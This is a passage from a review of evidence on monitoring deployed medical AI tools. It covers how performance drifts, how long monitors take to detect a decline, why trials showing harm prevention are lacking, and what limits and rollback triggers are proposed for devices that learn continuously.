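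The evidence that performance falls is good but less uniform. All four systems in Kopanitsa's study got worse, but the averaged AUROC at Trillium stayed level and a new troponin test in Toronto caused no shift. None of these studies used a random sample of the devices in use, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of devices decline.

Vela and colleagues examined 128 combinations of a model and a data set in a 2022 study, and *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that quality declined over time in 91% of them. The data were not all medical, and the same kinds of model appeared repeatedly, so this figure, which people sometimes quote when discussing medical AI, does not mean that 91% of medical AI tools will fail.

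### Detection often comes late

How quickly monitoring detects a problem depends mostly on what has gone wrong. If an algorithm stops running, a weekly count will reveal it. If the inputs change, a monitor may take from two weeks to several months to detect it, depending on the size of the change and the number of patients. A fall in accuracy takes longest to detect, because the hospital also has to wait for labels. If a hospital isn't monitoring at all, it may not discover a problem until a clinician complains.

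The faster signals are also harder to act on. At Trillium, the monitor detected a change in the X-rays while average performance stayed level. A manager who received that alarm would not know whether to retrain the model, suspend it or do nothing. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of chest X-ray monitoring, examines what action is justified when monitors disagree.

In none of these published cases did a live monitor detect a fall in a diagnostic tool's accuracy and a hospital respond before patients were affected. There is good evidence that monitoring catches technical failures in time. For a gradual loss of accuracy, the evidence comes from replays, simulations and statistical calculations, and the calculations suggest that a single hospital will often be too slow.

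### No study has shown that detection prevents harm

None of these studies compared hospitals that monitor a tool with hospitals that use the same tool without monitoring, so none could show whether monitoring protects patients. Luis and colleagues did not evaluate any corrective action, and Subasri and colleagues measured predictions rather than patients' health. At Mayo Clinic, the new routing rules probably saved time, since the software had often run for more than an hour on a large image before failing. But there was no comparison group, and the benefit was to staff and to how quickly clinicians received images.

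A rough calculation shows why such a trial would be difficult. Suppose that the stroke tool's sensitivity falls to 85% at the start of the year in one hospital in ten, and that without monitoring nobody notices before the year ends. The tool then misses about 26 extra occlusions at each affected hospital. If a CUSUM chart detects the fall after 86 days and the tool is repaired immediately, it misses six extra. Averaged over all the hospitals, monitoring prevents two missed occlusions per hospital per year, compared with 29 that the tool misses anyway. A trial would need roughly 250 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

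Large trials of AI are possible. Luis and colleagues point to LungIMPACT, a randomised NHS trial that evaluated more than 90,000 chest X-rays. It tested whether using AI to put urgent X-rays first could speed up the diagnostic pathway, not whether monitoring the AI made patients safer. A more practical design might introduce monitoring at different hospitals on different dates and measure how long each fall in performance lasts. This could show whether hospitals repair a failing tool sooner, though it would not prove a benefit to health.

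For now, the belief that detection prevents harm depends on the reasonable assumption that someone will see the alarm, believe it, find the cause and make a change that helps. The Mayo Clinic example shows that a well-staffed team can do all this for technical faults in software it built itself. A hospital that buys its software can't change the model and may have nobody assigned to check the dashboard.

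### Limits and connections on devices that learn

None of these studies tested a lower performance limit or a connection to the manufacturer on a device that learns continuously in clinical use. Cook and colleagues, Kopanitsa, Kore and colleagues, and Luis and colleagues studied locked models. Subasri and colleagues let a model update itself repeatedly, but only on old records. The Toronto team behind CHARTwatch retrained its model but did not put the new versions into use.

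iLet and Acumen learn from live patients, but neither clinical trial checked whether a minimum level of performance would have stopped a device that had learned badly.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) calls the platform a "continuously monitored learning loop". The loop consists of running each model silently before clinicians see its output, logging every result and collecting clinicians' corrections. These precautions are sensible and would supply good data for an update, but they are not evidence that a model can safely change itself between one patient and the next.

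Al-Horani and Tadesse propose some of the most specific limits. They would require a review if AUROC fell by more than 5%, the calibration slope moved by more than 20% or the Brier score rose by more than 15%. The most serious of their three alert levels leads to rollback. They do not report a clinical test of these triggers, and they tell hospitals to adjust the numbers to their own patients and tolerance of risk. The experiments at Trillium give a reason for caution, since averaged scores there moved by less than 3% when the mix of hospital sites changed. That would not have set off a 5% trigger on the average, regardless of how performance on individual findings changed.

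FAMOS comes closest to testing a connection because it sends results to a central dashboard, but an independent company runs it, not the AI's manufacturer, and the study did not include a repair. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* treats monitoring as largely the hospital's job, defining it as something the institution using the device carries out.

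Anyone who does build such a connection could lose records, as the second trust did. The plan for a 30-day break in the stroke tool's connection relied on the device storing its log and sending it afterwards. If the tool deleted its records after 30 days, as the FAMOS platform did, another day of performance records would be lost for each day the break lasted beyond that.
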